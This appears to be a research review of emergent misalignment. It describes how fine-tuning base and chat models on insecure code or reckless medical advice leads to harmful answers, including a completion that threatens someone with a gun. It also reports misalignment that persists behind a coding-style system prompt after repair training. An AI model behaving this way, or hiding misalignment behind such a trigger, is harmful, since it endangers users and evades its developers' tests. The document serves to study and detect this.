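GPT-4o could already answer questions before it was fine-tuned on insecure code, and the fine-tuning only changed its answers. If a developer starts from a base model, one narrow dataset might both teach the model to answer questions in general and make its answers harmful.

Schreiber and Goldstein provide the most direct evidence on base models. They trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They asked each version to complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1, a chat model, wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code version wrote about threatening the person with a gun. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 (fully aligned). The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored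 in each of two training runs. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Model | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Each base model showed a significant effect in only one run. This suggests that fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model worse even if it has no safety tuning to lose, but the evidence is weak. Chat tuning had no consistent influence, since the effect was larger in DeepSeek's chat model than in its base model but absent in Qwen's chat model. Only two of the 12 models had a significant effect in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters.

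Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12 models. But the sentences they had to complete often concerned safety and harm, which is close to the subject of the training data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect with other datasets, even in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

Schreiber and Goldstein chose sentence completions so that base models would not need to follow instructions. Their results therefore can't show whether a base model starts to answer questions after fine-tuning and does so maliciously. Subtracting the secure-code score would also hide any general answering ability, because fine-tuning on either secure or insecure code should produce it. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on code brought out some instruction following, though less on average than fine-tuning on maths or poems.

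Other studies suggest that emergent misalignment does not require prior safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found it in models without such training, but a model without safety training may still have been instruction-tuned. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 result from Betley and colleagues that emergent misalignment also seems to arise in pretrained models.

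The form of the training text may matter as well as its content. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text linked to misaligned behaviour and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written instruction-response pairs made from the same content did. The pairs differed from the documents in both format and authorship, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Xie and colleagues' experiments with web articles leave a similar question open for instruction following.

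A more direct test would be to train one copy of a base model on good medical advice and another on reckless medical advice, then ask both about unrelated subjects. Raters would score how well each answer addressed the question and, separately, how harmful it was. If both copies answered the questions but only one answered maliciously, that copy's small dataset would have produced both instruction following and misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that common tests of emergent misalignment don't always distinguish it from a loss of capability, which is why the scores should be separate. For example, a base model that rambles about violence hasn't necessarily given a malicious answer.

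### When and how to test

Testing only the finished model can miss a safer version from earlier in training. In the runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment after insecure-code training, the models had learned 93% of the task on average, and the two base models at least 98%, by the last checkpoint without a significant misalignment effect. But one measure is not enough to identify a safer checkpoint, because in one of these runs, with DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, truthfulness began to decline after only three steps, when the model had learned 6% of the task.

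A developer who finds misalignment can try to train it away. Wang and colleagues restored alignment with a few hundred harmless examples, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that such a repair can be incomplete. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions only 0.1% of the time. When a system prompt about coding came first, it still gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of them.

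Testing a poem-writing model only with poem titles would not reveal that it also answers general requests. In this case, the remaining misalignment did not show up in tests that used only general questions. Developers should therefore test with unrelated and harmful questions, both on their own and inside the prompt format used in training.
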